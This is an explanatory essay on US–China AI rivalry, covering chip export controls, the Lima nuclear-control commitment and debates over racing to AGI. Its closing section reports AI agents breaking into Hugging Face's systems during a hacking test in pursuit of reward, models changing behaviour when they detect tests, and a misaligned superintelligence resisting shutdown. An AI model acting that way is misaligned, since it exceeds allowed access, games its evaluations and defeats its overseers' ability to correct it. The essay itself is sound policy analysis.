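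A month later the outgoing Biden administration tried to ration AI chips worldwide. Its "diffusion rule" of January 2025 gave 18 close allies and partners almost unrestricted access and barred exports to China and other countries under American arms embargoes. It capped imports by every other country at the computing power of about 50,000 H100s through 2027, unless a buyer qualified for special status. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) lists India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates in this middle group. The rule also introduced the first export controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

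Companies were due to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule by 15 May 2025, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments. But according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), it warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world risked breaking American law, and that supplying data centres that trained models for Chinese companies was a red flag.

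### Selling chips under licence

In April 2025, the Trump administration began requiring licences to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China. It promised in July to grant them, and in August agreed to let Nvidia sell the chip there in return for 15% of the revenue. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying it.

In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales to China of the H200, which scores more than three times the 2022 limit. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions BIS set in January 2026. Exports could not reduce the supply to American customers, China could receive at most half as many chips as Nvidia sold for use in the United States, and an independent US laboratory had to test the chips. They also faced a 25% tariff when they passed through the United States.

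This came close to restoring the policy that Sullivan had rejected. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's Rubin chips (The Straits Times, *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*), and the cap of one half also sets the American position relative to China's. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, argued that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued that keeping American companies out of China would help their Chinese competitors.

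But few H200s reached mainland China, mostly because Beijing would not let them in. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers. Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible in July 2026. In August China allowed the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company had an American licence for up to about 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. By November several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each, while about 600,000 were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter.

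Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200 family to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it announced that it had stopped shipping them but did not explain why.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

Earlier rules had restricted chip shipments to China and to Chinese companies abroad, but Chinese companies could still rent chips in foreign data centres. On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule against large-scale rentals of this kind, which took effect three days later. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), uses "super intelligence" in the official American sense of AI of every kind, so the rule applies to ordinary AI chips. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although BIS belongs to the Commerce Department, whose head,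 Howard Lutnick, was being criticised in Congress as too lax.

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips or servers to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing to restricted companies. These are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the number of these countries at 22, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the threshold at about 750 H100 or H200 chips.

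A total of 750 H100s is very little for training a frontier model. At 40% of their top speed, they perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. They would need about two years to perform 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is roughly what outside analysts think OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in 2023.

BIS tried to anticipate the obvious ways round the threshold:

- Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot split a large cluster among several sites.
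- The rule covers customers from other countries that train models for Chinese companies or supply models to them.
- If a data centre will not say who its customers are, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use.
- Chips already installed abroad need a licence if their owner starts using them for Chinese customers above the threshold.

Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain licences. The only use-based exemption is for commercial recommender systems, which rank products or posts for users, and it requires a report to BIS. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* adds that the exemption excludes systems that generate new content.

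One remaining gap is that a Chinese company could rent slightly fewer than 750 chips at each of many unconnected data centres. It could not easily train one large model on them, because training needs fast links between chips, but it could run many copies of a finished model.

The rule separately requires licences for nearly all shipments of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on to China. Recipients with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt, though the rule requires monthly reports, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals among preapproved companies. The government can add countries and has threatened to restrict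 imports from those that tolerate evasion.

Chip factories face tighter limits on working for designers that BIS has not cleared, which immediately affects some Israeli companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) questions BIS's claim that some past arrangements with Chinese customers were already illegal.

BIS also formally repealed most of the diffusion rule, including its controls on model weights. Removing those controls seems inconsistent with the new rule's purpose, since a company with stolen weights can skip the training.

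John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, said that the rule would "help protect America's lead in the AI race". China's Commerce Ministry responded on 17 November that the rule violated the consensus between the two presidents and that China would take countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The Foreign Ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". A week later, however, China extended its suspension of a ban on mineral exports to the United States.

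### Whether the controls work

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have taken into China. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Huang used to deny that chips were being diverted. On 3 December 2026, however, he acknowledged to a Senate committee that computers containing restricted Nvidia chips were reaching China, according to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling*. He maintained that Nvidia had never knowingly sold to smugglers.

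Chinese companies probably gained access to more chips by renting them abroad than by smuggling them. Patel said in January 2025 that Malaysia alone had been adding around three gigawatts of data centre capacity over a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling, so three gigawatts could in principle run about two million H100s. Much of the capacity served other customers or ran other machines, but even a tenth of it could run more chips than the middle estimate of the number smuggled in a year.

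The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule might cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data centre revenue the following year. Nvidia expected no effect on its total revenue, because it already had more orders than it could fill. If both are right, the chips will go to other buyers, many of them American, and the rule will widen the gap in compute by increasing American supply as well as reducing that of its rivals.

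Chinese production figures suggest that the equipment controls have hurt the country's chipmaking. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. He had an interest in showing that the controls worked, and the figure may be too low. But three times as many H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026, and each is about 25% faster than Huawei's main chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, and has about 50% more memory bandwidth.

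China also has much less compute than the United States. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI hardware, found in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its database of AI supercomputers and China about 15%. The database covered only 10–20% of the world's total, and Chinese owners may hide their machines. Under the earlier assumptions about software, a ratio of five to one would delay China by about a year and a half. Most estimates of the US lead in model capability are shorter than that, so China is probably making up for some of its hardware disadvantage through better software, distillation and rented chips.

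### Self-reliance and retaliation

Critics argue that the controls give China's chipmakers a large home market without Nvidia, which they would otherwise lack. Chinese AI companies would rather buy the best chips, but if they cannot, their money pays for Huawei's next design. In a decade, these critics say, China might have a chip industry that Washington could no longer restrict. Chinese chips took over much of the home market in 2026, which partly supports this argument.

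Supporters of the controls reply that China was pursuing self-reliance long before 2022. It set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014, and when Washington offered H200s, Beijing kept most of them out to protect domestic suppliers. Critics can answer that Beijing had just learned from the reversals over the H20 how risky it was to depend on American chips. The 2026 evidence fits both accounts, though it counts against the hope that renewed sales would stop China's chip programme.

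The objection is also weaker against controls on chipmaking equipment than against controls on chips. A ban on chip sales increases demand for Chinese chips, but a Chinese factory without the best machines has trouble meeting that demand. China may eventually learn to build the machines too.

How much the long-run effects of export controls matter depends on when AGI arrives. If it arrives within five years, a chip shortage in China now could be decisive, even if the shortage leads to a strong Chinese chip industry in the 2030s. If AGI arrives in the 2040s, the United States may have given up its influence over China's chip supply long before needing it.

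The controls also resemble a security dilemma. American officials present them as protection against a stronger Chinese military, but in China they look like an attempt to keep the country permanently behind. In December 2024, China retaliated against the Biden administration's chip curbs by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, which chipmakers need (The Straits Times, *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce*, 2026). During the 2025 trade war, Chinese export controls helped force Washington to back down.

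Defenders of the controls usually reply that China would compete just as hard without them, and that a hostile China is less dangerous with less compute. China's restraint in November 2026 gives this reply some support, because Beijing threatened countermeasures but then extended the pause on its minerals ban. But the extension lasts only two months. According to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), the wider trade truce ends on 10 January 2027 and the pause on 27 January. Data centres have until 17 February to obtain their licences, so unless Beijing extends the pause again, it will have to decide about the minerals before it knows how strictly Washington will enforce the rule.

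## 2023–2024: The first US–China talks on AI

The United States and China began official talks about the dangers of AI in November 2023, two weeks after Washington tightened its chip rules. Over the next year, their representatives met at Bletchley Park in England, Woodside in California, Geneva and Lima. They signed no treaty. After most of these meetings, each government published its own account, called a readout, so the best evidence that they agreed on something is that both governments reported it.

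### Bletchley and Woodside

The British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Its *AI Safety Summit introduction* named two risks as the summit's focus: misuse, such as using AI to help with biological or cyber attacks, and loss of control, in which advanced AI systems stop following human intentions.

The United States, China and 26 other countries joined the European Union in issuing the Bletchley Declaration (2023). They acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm through deliberate misuse or unintended problems of control. But they set no limits on any system and arranged no inspections. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, offered to help build an international "governance framework", according to the South China Morning Post's *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence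 safety* (2023). On the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments that did not include China agreed to work with AI companies on testing new models.

Biden and Xi met in Woodside, near San Francisco, on 15 November 2023. They agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, but the two sides described the purpose differently. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the talks were to "address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported the agreement in *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), but did not mention risk. The ministry listed AI with climate change as a field for cooperation, and complained that American export controls deprived the Chinese people of their right to development.

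The Americans had also wanted a promise to keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Beijing did not agree to this, or even to formal discussions on the subject, though one expert quoted in Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) had thought that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree" to it. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* reports that Sullivan was left to keep raising the issue with Wang Yi, China's senior foreign policy official.

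### Geneva and the United Nations

The promised talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, which also included officials from the Commerce Department. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. Geopolitechs's translation of the Chinese readout lists officials from the ministries of science and industry, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither side's published list includes anyone from its defence ministry.

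The Americans kept expectations low before the meeting. A senior official ruled out joint research and said that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation", according to CNBC Africa's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*. This excluded the concession China most wanted. The official also declined to say whether nuclear weapons would be a priority.

The White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) reports that the two sides exchanged views on AI safety and risk management. The Americans said that AI had to be safe and trustworthy for countries to enjoy its benefits, and raised concerns about its misuse, "including by the PRC". They also wanted to keep lines of communication open.

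The Chinese account, *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (CGTN, 2024), reports that China protested against American "restrictions and repression" in AI and called for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing the technology. It also reports that both sides recognised that AI brings opportunities as well as risks. It does not mention Chinese misuse of AI.

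The governments agreed on almost nothing in Geneva except that AI has risks. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) concedes that the session produced no significant results but says it identified critical risks that needed further work. The two sides held no second session while Biden was president.

The United States and China cooperated more easily at the UN General Assembly, where each co-sponsored the other's AI resolution. The American resolution, adopted on 21 March 2024, promoted "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. The Chinese one, adopted on 1 July, called for international support to help developing countries build their own AI capacity. It also favoured an open and non-discriminatory business environment, language that fits China's complaints about export controls.

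The Assembly adopted both resolutions without a vote. Neither is legally binding, and both cover only non-military AI, so a government could support them without changing its weapons programmes, its chip policy or its plans for frontier models. The texts show that America wanted to be known for promoting safety standards, and China for promoting poorer countries' access to AI.

### The Lima commitment

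Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese readout, reproduced with the American one in Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima*, includes this commitment in almost the same words.

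Both governments also said they wanted more international cooperation on AI. Only the White House reported that the presidents had affirmed the need to address AI risks and improve AI safety, and had stressed prudence in developing military AI. The presidents may have discussed these points, but China did not publicly commit to them.

The United States had already made a broader promise about nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects each country's statements and lists none for China before Lima. The wording has varied:

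| Date | Who made the statement | What humans are to control |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | United States, Britain and France | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| October 2022 | United States | All actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or stop using them |
| November 2024 | United States and China | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
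| November 2025 | China | "All relevant weapons systems" |
| May 2026 | United States | Informing and executing the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons |

Because the American promise includes the word "informing," it also requires a human to take part in critical steps before the decision, such as judging whether an attack is under way. The Lima sentence covers only the decision itself.

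Getting even this much took over a year. In June 2023 Sullivan announced that the United States would seek a global accord against letting AI authorise nuclear strikes without a human, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. Other countries hesitated too. The United States included human control of nuclear weapons in a draft declaration on military AI in February 2023, then removed it from the November version so that more states would sign. In September 2024 China declined to endorse a Seoul summit document that repeated the broader Western wording.

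Sullivan gives two reasons for the delay. Chinese officials distrust American proposals for reducing risk, and agreeing would separate Beijing from Moscow, which had opposed similar language in international bodies. Lawfare adds that the United States had nothing to trade, because it had already made the promise on its own. Beijing may also have valued the offer less because it came from an adversary, a bias that psychologists call reactive devaluation. The dispute over Taiwan was another obstacle. In July 2024, China cancelled a meeting on nuclear arms control to protest an American arms sale to the island, according to heise online's *USA and China*.

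None of this explains why China changed its mind. When a reporter in Lima asked Sullivan whether Beijing's position had changed, he said only that the two sides now had an agreement they had not had at Woodside.

### What the promise is worth

Supporters see the Lima agreement as the first step towards arms control for AI. Jake Sullivan told reporters afterwards that countries had to start with basic principles and build from there (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). He did not expect anyone to hand nuclear weapons to AI soon, but he worried that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything about either technology. Chris McGuire, who worked on the issue in the White House, points out in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that China is rarely willing to say anything on nuclear policy.

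Yet Sullivan himself called it nuclear risk reduction, meaning practices that help avoid mistakes and miscalculation, rather than arms control, which he defined as limits on how many weapons a country has and where it puts them. Pranay Vaddi, then the senior arms control official on the National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that getting the same sentence into two readouts was a win, but "I wouldn't call it an agreement".

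Sceptics object that neither country gave anything up. McGuire recalls that when he proposed the American promise in 2021, Pentagon officials wondered why anyone would let AI decide. Giving up an option that nobody wants is a small concession, but it was still a concession, because China took some diplomatic risk with Russia and spent a year avoiding the commitment.

The Lima promise might become harder to keep. Rendall and colleagues warn that automated launch could appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and cite as a precedent the Soviet "dead hand" system, which was meant to make retaliation possible even if a first strike had killed the country's leaders. If one country's AI threatened the other's second-strike capability, the weaker side might want a similar system. It would then have the strongest reason to break the promise, and its rival would probably not find out.

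Verification is the hardest problem. Inspectors can count missiles, but a launch centre could look the same whether its software advises an officer or replaces one. Vaddi notes that checking the promise would require each side to understand how the other's armed forces use AI, which both keep secret. The two governments have also not defined "human control". It could mean having a human "in the loop", so that a weapon cannot fire until a person authorises it, or "on the loop", so that it can fire unless a person intervenes. In *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI-nuclear nexus* (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI finds that states have no shared understanding of these concepts.

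Even perfect compliance would leave much of the danger in place. McGuire wants AI throughout the American systems that detect attacks and carry orders, as long as the president makes the decision to launch. But if an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles and the president launched in response, the launch would still comply because a human made the decision.

*Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) therefore proposes replacing the rule with a limit on the probability of an accident, as regulators do for nuclear power stations. It suggests keeping the risk of accidental launch below one in ten million per year. An analyst would list the events that could start an accident, then multiply the frequency of each by the chances that each safeguard fails. Suppose an AI warning system produces one false alarm a year, other sensors fail to correct one false alarm in 1,000, and officials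 miss one in 100 of those that reach them. The risk is then 1 in 100,000 a year, a hundred times the proposed limit, even though humans make every decision. If officials come to trust the system and miss one in ten, the risk rises tenfold.

This method deals with the actual danger better than the Lima sentence, but it needs numbers that nobody has. No country has fought a nuclear war with AI advisers. The failures also may not be independent, since the same cyberattack could mislead both the sensors and the officials. Saltini and Pan accept that it may be impossible to quantify the risk with confidence. Agreeing on a limit would also require both governments to be far more open about their warning systems than either has been.

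So far the sceptics have the better case. The United States had already made a broader promise, China's cannot be verified, and as of July 2026 the Arms Control Association knew of no active discussions among the major nuclear powers on putting the principle into practice. A 2026 statement on military decisions returned to the subject. The Lima meeting did show that China would discuss AI and nuclear weapons with the United States despite Russian objections, which had been in doubt a year earlier.

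### AGI and loss of control

Neither government's readouts of Woodside, Geneva and Lima contain the terms "AGI", "superintelligence" or "loss of control". The closest term in the American readouts is "advanced AI systems", which does not appear in the Chinese versions. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), China's Foreign Ministry described the Geneva agenda as the "technological risks of AI, global governance and other issues of respective concern". Both phrases are broad enough to include AGI, and officials may have discussed it in private. The human control affirmed at Lima concerns what people choose to delegate to a machine, not whether they could stop a machine that resisted them.

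Only the Bletchley summit had loss of control on its official agenda, and the British had put it there. The University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023) confirms that participants discussed it at the roundtables. The summit's declaration is about "frontier AI" and does not mention AGI or superintelligence.

Scientists from the two countries were much more direct. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began in England in October 2023, brought together leading researchers such as Yoshua Bengio of Canada, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Diplomats call such meetings Track 2 because the participants do not represent their governments.

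At their second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed five red lines. AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval and help, seek power, assist in making weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on their own, or deceive their makers about their abilities. A country that observed the first red line could still use AI in research, but people would have to approve each round of self-improvement. This would slow an intelligence explosion and give a country that was behind more time to catch up.

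In Venice that September, the group warned that losing control of AI could be catastrophic for humanity. It called for agreements on how to respond to AI emergencies, for developers to demonstrate that powerful systems are safe, and for research into how to verify what other countries are doing. The last proposal addresses the weakness of the Lima promise, since a government has little reason to hold back its own AI if it cannot tell whether its rival is doing the same.

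The scientists could agree on more than the diplomats partly because none of them could commit a government, close a laboratory or lift an export control. Sullivan considers talks between scientists valuable but no substitute for direct contact between governments.

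## 2024: The proposal that the United States should reach AGI first

In June 2024, three weeks after the Geneva talks, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued against relying on agreements with China. He called the hope of an international safety treaty "fanciful" and wrote that the United States had to win the race to superintelligence. He was clearly writing about military power. American politicians and executives had talked about an AI race for years, but Mateusz notes that it was often unclear whether they meant world domination or ordinary economic competition.

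### Aschenbrenner's argument

The case in *Situational Awareness* has five premises:

1. A country with a long enough lead in superintelligence could defeat any other country, even a nuclear power.
2. China could get there first if the United States fails to protect its lead.
3. A Chinese victory could make dictatorship permanent.
4. No treaty would reliably stop either country from racing.
5. A long lead would give the United States time to make superintelligence safe.

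He concludes that the United States and its democratic allies must get there first, preferably about two years ahead.

The first premise depends on how fast military technology advances. Aschenbrenner imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers making a century of military progress in less than ten years. His main historical comparison is the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. He cites 292 coalition deaths and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi deaths, and says the coalition lost 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Like Kokotajlo, he reasons that faster progress makes a short lead matter more, so a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, or even a few months in a rapid intelligence explosion, might be as decisive as the coalition's lead was.

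The Gulf War is good evidence that better technology can win battles with few losses. But the coalition bombed Iraq for more than five weeks before the ground war, Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and Saddam Hussein was still in power afterwards. Aschenbrenner believes superintelligence could also destroy a nuclear arsenal before its owner could use it, but other strategists dispute this.

On the second premise, Aschenbrenner admitted that the best Chinese models of 2024 only matched those of second-tier American laboratories. But China could already make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, and in ten years it had built about as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He expected that within a few years, American companies' better algorithms would be worth as much as having a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times as large. But he warned that a spy could pass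 on the main ideas behind those algorithms in a one-hour call. China might also steal a finished model that could do AI research, take fewer precautions with it and reach superintelligence first.

This is a stronger reason to guard the laboratories, which Aschenbrenner considers the most urgent task, than to speed them up, because discoveries at a badly guarded laboratory will soon help China too.

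The third premise is that AI could make dictatorships harder to end. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders or join a coup. A dictator could replace them with robots programmed to obey, and could use AI to search every citizen's communications for dissent. Aschenbrenner says that he does not know what the Chinese leadership intends, but that its record gives no reason to trust it with this much power.

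He rejects a treaty because countries would gain too much by cheating. He argues that American and Soviet arms control worked in the 1980s because each side kept thousands of nuclear weapons, so a secret programme to build more could not have disarmed the other side. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a country could gain that lead by cheating. This is a serious objection to an agreement that nobody can check, but it is weaker if cheating requires enormous data centres that other countries can see.

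The last premise makes racing look like the cautious choice. Suppose the leader finds halfway through an intelligence explosion that it needs six months to make its AI safe. With a two-year lead, it can stop for six months and still be 18 months ahead. With a two-month lead, it would end up four months behind, so it would probably carry on. A long lead is also better in the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, unless gaining it makes the rival too hostile.

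Aschenbrenner proposes that once the United States is clearly winning, it should offer China a deal. The United States would stay out of China's affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept limits on its own programme. His precedent is the American offer to help countries with civilian nuclear power if they gave up nuclear weapons. But it is hard for a country that could dominate the world to prove that it never will. If Beijing doubted the promise, its best chance to act would be before the American lead became irreversible. Aschenbrenner acknowledges this danger, writing that at least initially "the incentives for first-strikes will be tremendous".

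In *The Project*, the next chapter of his series, he predicted that the American government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He argued that a startup could not keep out Chinese intelligence, and that the government would not let a private company command the most powerful weapon in history. The companies might work for the government much as defence contractors do, so he did not necessarily expect nationalisation.

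### The coalition and the commission

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a more diplomatic version in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Under his "entente strategy", a coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, build AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated and eventually find it better to give up competing.

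The offer to share benefits gives other countries a reason other than fear to cooperate. But the plan works only if China cannot catch up while the coalition is growing. Mateusz also asks what the coalition would do if China refused the bargain. The United States did not attack Moscow when the Soviet Union was catching up in nuclear weapons, and a war with China would probably be far bloodier than any war the United States has started. If nobody is willing to use the coalition's military lead, it puts little pressure on China to accept.

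In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and it wanted the Pentagon to give their supplies its highest priority rating.

The commission offered little evidence that China was also racing to build AGI. According to Mateusz, the journalist Garrison Lovely criticized the commission for citing nothing to support its claims that the Chinese government intended to develop AGI for a decisive advantage. China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI was public, but it was not a plan to build AGI. Unlike the original Manhattan Project, the commission's proposal was public, so the Chinese government could read it and might respond by starting the race that the commission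 feared.

The government did not set up the programme. The Trump administration instead left AGI to private companies and tried to remove the obstacles they faced. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls victory "imperative" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against racing to AGI*).

President Trump's order of 24 November 2025, which launched the Genesis Mission, came closer to the commission's language by comparing the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. It directed the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and federal scientific data into a platform for AI research. But the platform is meant to speed up work in fields such as biotechnology, nuclear fusion and semiconductors, not to produce AGI. The next month Trump agreed to the sale of H200 chips to China. Rendall and colleagues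 take the repeated loosening of chip controls as a sign that Washington has not consistently been racing either.

### Three dangers in the same premises

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts, for the sake of argument, the two main assumptions behind the case for racing: that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. It argues that anyone who believes both should expect a race to be extremely dangerous.

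The first danger is war. A country that expects a rival's superintelligence to cancel its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack while it still can. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways in which the United States might avoid this:

- China might not realise what superintelligence means. But then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to race.
- The United States might hide its progress. But a project this large needs buildings, electricity and staff that China could watch.
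- China might think it could still win. But then the race would be close, and the United States would have no spare time for safety.

Spying creates a similar problem. If China can steal American research, it can keep up, and if it cannot, it has more reason to attack.

The first of these replies is too hasty. Aschenbrenner thinks that China has not yet recognized the importance of AGI but will, so a country that shared his view might want to build its lead before then. But a national project funded by Congress would be likely to alert China.

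Rendall and colleagues also doubt that a nuclear power would start a war over research that looks harmless, at least while most politicians regard superintelligence as science fiction. They are more worried about miscalculation. Planes and missiles are easy to count, but nobody can measure AI well, so two governments might each enter a crisis expecting to win. Such a crisis could easily arise over Taiwan and its chip factories.

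The second danger in *The Manhattan Trap* is losing control of the superintelligence, and the third is losing democracy at home. Whoever controlled an AI that could defeat China's armed forces, whether a president, a general or a company's chief executive, could probably defeat the rest of the American government too. Aschenbrenner's worry about obedient robot soldiers applies to all of them. He hopes that the American constitution would restrain them, but a race would leave Congress and the courts little time to work out how to do so, and much of the project would be secret.

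*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* lists the risk of being overtaken in place of the domestic danger. At most one country can win, and Rendall and colleagues point out that it might not be the United States. If an American project led China to make AGI a national priority, the United States would have created the competitor Aschenbrenner feared.

### When holding back pays

Many supporters of racing admit that it is dangerous but think that either country would be worse off if it alone stopped. In game theory this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Katzke and Futerman think the situation is instead a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back if the other did, and races only if it expects the other to race.

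The difference depends on how a country ranks four outcomes. The table below gives the payoffs to one country, and those of its rival are the same with the roles reversed. The first four rows follow the steps by which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise the racers' view, and the last uses the payoffs from *The Manhattan Trap*. (The printed version describes a trust dilemma only if the second country's payoff comes first in each pair.)

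| View of the race | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | How likely the rival must be to hold back for restraint to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racers' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Racing always pays more |
| A race between two is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Racing always pays more |
| Winning is also worth less | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 100%, and then only a tie |
| Cooperation is also worth more | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | More than 33% |
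| *The Manhattan Trap* | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | More than 11% |

The last column is calculated from the others. Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. In the fourth row, holding back is worth 5p on average, while racing is worth 3p + 1 × (1 − p), or 1 + 2p. Holding back is better when 5p > 1 + 2p, or when p is above one third. In the last row, holding back is better when 10p > 1 + p, or when p is above one ninth.

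The first two rows are prisoner's dilemmas, and the last two are trust dilemmas. The second row shows that each country will race even if a race between them would be terrible, as long as racing alone beats mutual restraint. Critics therefore have to show that even a country racing unopposed would do worse than if both held back, because it might lose control of its AI, provoke a war or fail to turn its lead into dominance.

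Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons to doubt the value of winning. Being one step ahead in AI may not be enough for dominance, which might require a lead of fifteen steps, and the rival can use theft or sabotage to keep the lead smaller than that. But they chose the payoffs to illustrate an order of preference, so the 33% is not a measurement. Raising the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 is also a judgement, based on the hope that the two countries would use the extra time to cooperate on safety.

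Every row assumes that holding back alone is the worst outcome. Some people disagree, arguing that if a race between both countries would probably lead to human extinction, it is worse than living under a rival's domination, so holding back is better whatever the rival does. The physicist Max Tegmark, whom Mateusz quotes, calls this a "suicide race". Cold warriors who said "better dead than Red" ranked extinction and domination the other way. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues, using its own formal model, that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

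### Losing control

How bad a race would be depends largely on the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. Part of the difficulty is that developers cannot write down everything they want. They train AI partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards behaviour that scores well on some measure, and a capable system may find ways to score well that the developers did not intend.

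In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. The evaluation group METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. Rendall and colleagues cite METR's report as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward.

Good behaviour in training can also have many causes. An AI might behave well because it has the goals its developers want, or because behaving well serves some other goal while they are watching. Frontier models can often tell when they are being tested, and they sometimes change their behaviour. A superintelligence with the wrong goal could be dangerous even if it did not hate people, because nearly any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off. It might take resources that people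 need and prevent them from stopping it.

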